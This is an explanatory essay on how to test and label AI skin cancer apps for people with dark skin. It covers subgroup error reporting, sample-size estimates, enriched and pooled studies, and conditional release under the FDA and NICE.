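The FDA's public summaries of AI devices give as little detail as those of oximeters. Only 166 of the 691 AI device summaries that researchers examined gave a sensitivity. Journal articles can also leave out important details. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies of programs that read breast cancer reports, found that only one study fully reported how the researchers had dealt with fairness, and six did not mention it. One team left the entries for sample size and bias assessment blank in its completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

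The FDA now requires the label on a skin cancer device for doctors to give performance in each relevant subgroup, describe the patients in the training data, and name any group in which the maker has not validated the device. A consumer app's label should include at least as much, in words its users can follow. A label for an imaginary app might read: "On light skin, this app missed 10 of every 100 skin cancers (likely range 8 to 13, from 565 cancers). On dark skin, it missed 14 of every 100 (likely range 10 to 21, from 139 cancers)."

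A label should not be accepted in place of a better app, because few people read labels and a warning about dark skin can shift responsibility for a poor product onto the people it serves badly. Publishing error rates and case counts is still useful, because journalists, doctors and competitors can use them to compare products. Companies may want to protect commercial secrets, but these figures reveal very little about how a program works.

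### When the disease is rare in a group

Melanoma is roughly 20 times rarer in Black Americans than in White Americans. If skin cancer were that much rarer among an app's dark-skinned users than in the earlier example, 0.1% of them would have it. Finding 139 cancers would then take 139,000 users, and finding 565 would take 565,000. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* gives the proportion of British skin cancers diagnosed in Black and Asian patients as 0.5%. At that rate, a study that enrolled every patient as they came would need about 27,800 cancers, more than an ordinary trial would find, to include 139 from those groups.

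The app is also less useful to groups in which cancer is rarer, even if its error rates are the same. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in both groups, about one alarm in 12 would indicate a real cancer in a group where 2% of users have cancer, but only one in 223 would in a group where 0.1% do.

**Enriched sampling** avoids much of the problem. Researchers can recruit dark-skinned patients at hospitals where doctors already suspect cancer, and ask them to photograph the lesion with the app before the biopsy. Sensitivity is measured only in people who have the disease, so their rarity in the population doesn't matter. But because someone has already noticed these cancers, they may be larger or more advanced than the ones a worried user photographs at home, which would make the app look better than it is. Reporting sensitivity by the size and stage of the cancer would reveal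 some of this bias. Researchers would also need enough melanomas of the palms, soles and nails, where the disease often appears in people with dark skin.

Even with 2,000 cancers on light skin, a study would need about 330 cancers on dark skin to show that the gap is under 5 points. Enrolling more light-skinned patients could lower that requirement to no fewer than about 283.

**Pooled studies** are the obvious way to get such numbers. If twenty hospitals each contributed seven cancers on dark skin a year, a study would have 140 after one year and about 280 after two. Every company could test its app on the same patients, much as volunteers wear several oximeters at once. The companies would have to agree on cameras, diagnoses and who holds the images, and they have little reason to cooperate unless a regulator or a large buyer insists.

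The company would need fewer cases to show that the app catches at least 80% of cancers on dark skin than to show that it works equally well on light and dark skin. If the app actually catches 90%, a study with about 108 cancers on dark skin would have an 80% chance of success. That result would rule out the worst failures but not a substantial gap between light and dark skin. The company could also limit the app to rashes, which are common on skin of every color, though people would probably still photograph their moles.

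Withholding the app from people with dark skin avoids false reassurance, and it is the honest choice for a company that has no evidence. But it also stops the company from collecting the data needed to end the exclusion, and it does nothing about existing delays in care. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* records one stakeholder's comment that about a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent referral pathways, and that the delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. NICE accepted that there was an unmet need, but an app that misses many cancers on dark skin does not meet it.

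**Conditional release** is meant to avoid both problems. In 2022, the FDA's advisers wanted companies to study all skin types, with some flexibility for those in which skin cancer is rare, such as a smaller study before sale and another afterward. The FDA followed much of this advice. When it requires a study after sale, it generally expects the company to enroll the first patient within six months of agreeing on a plan, half within two years and all within three.

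England's conditions for DERM are more protective. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* adds a review by a health professional for lesions on black or brown skin while the company gathers the missing evidence. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data come too late or are unlikely to settle the question. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that DERM has so far performed about as well in patients with black or brown skin as in others, but the second review remains because there have been few cases.

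Without a hospital's patient records, a consumer app could take years to gather the evidence from its own users. If an app had a million users a year, 5% of them dark-skinned, a cancer rate of 0.1% would mean about 50 cases in that group annually. Reaching 139 cases would take nearly three years, and reaching 565 would take more than 11, even if the developer learned of every diagnosis.

For a skin cancer app, conditional release combined with an enriched, pooled study seems the best of these options. Until the study includes enough cancers on dark skin, the app should not tell dark-skinned users on its own that a lesion is low risk, and a dermatologist should review their photographs. SkinVision's reviewers did this for all users within 48 hours, a delay that matters little for most moles. Dermatologists are somewhat less accurate on dark skin, so their review reduces the risk but does not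 remove it. The company should commit to a deadline, perhaps the FDA's three years, for publishing the results or no longer offering the app to that group.
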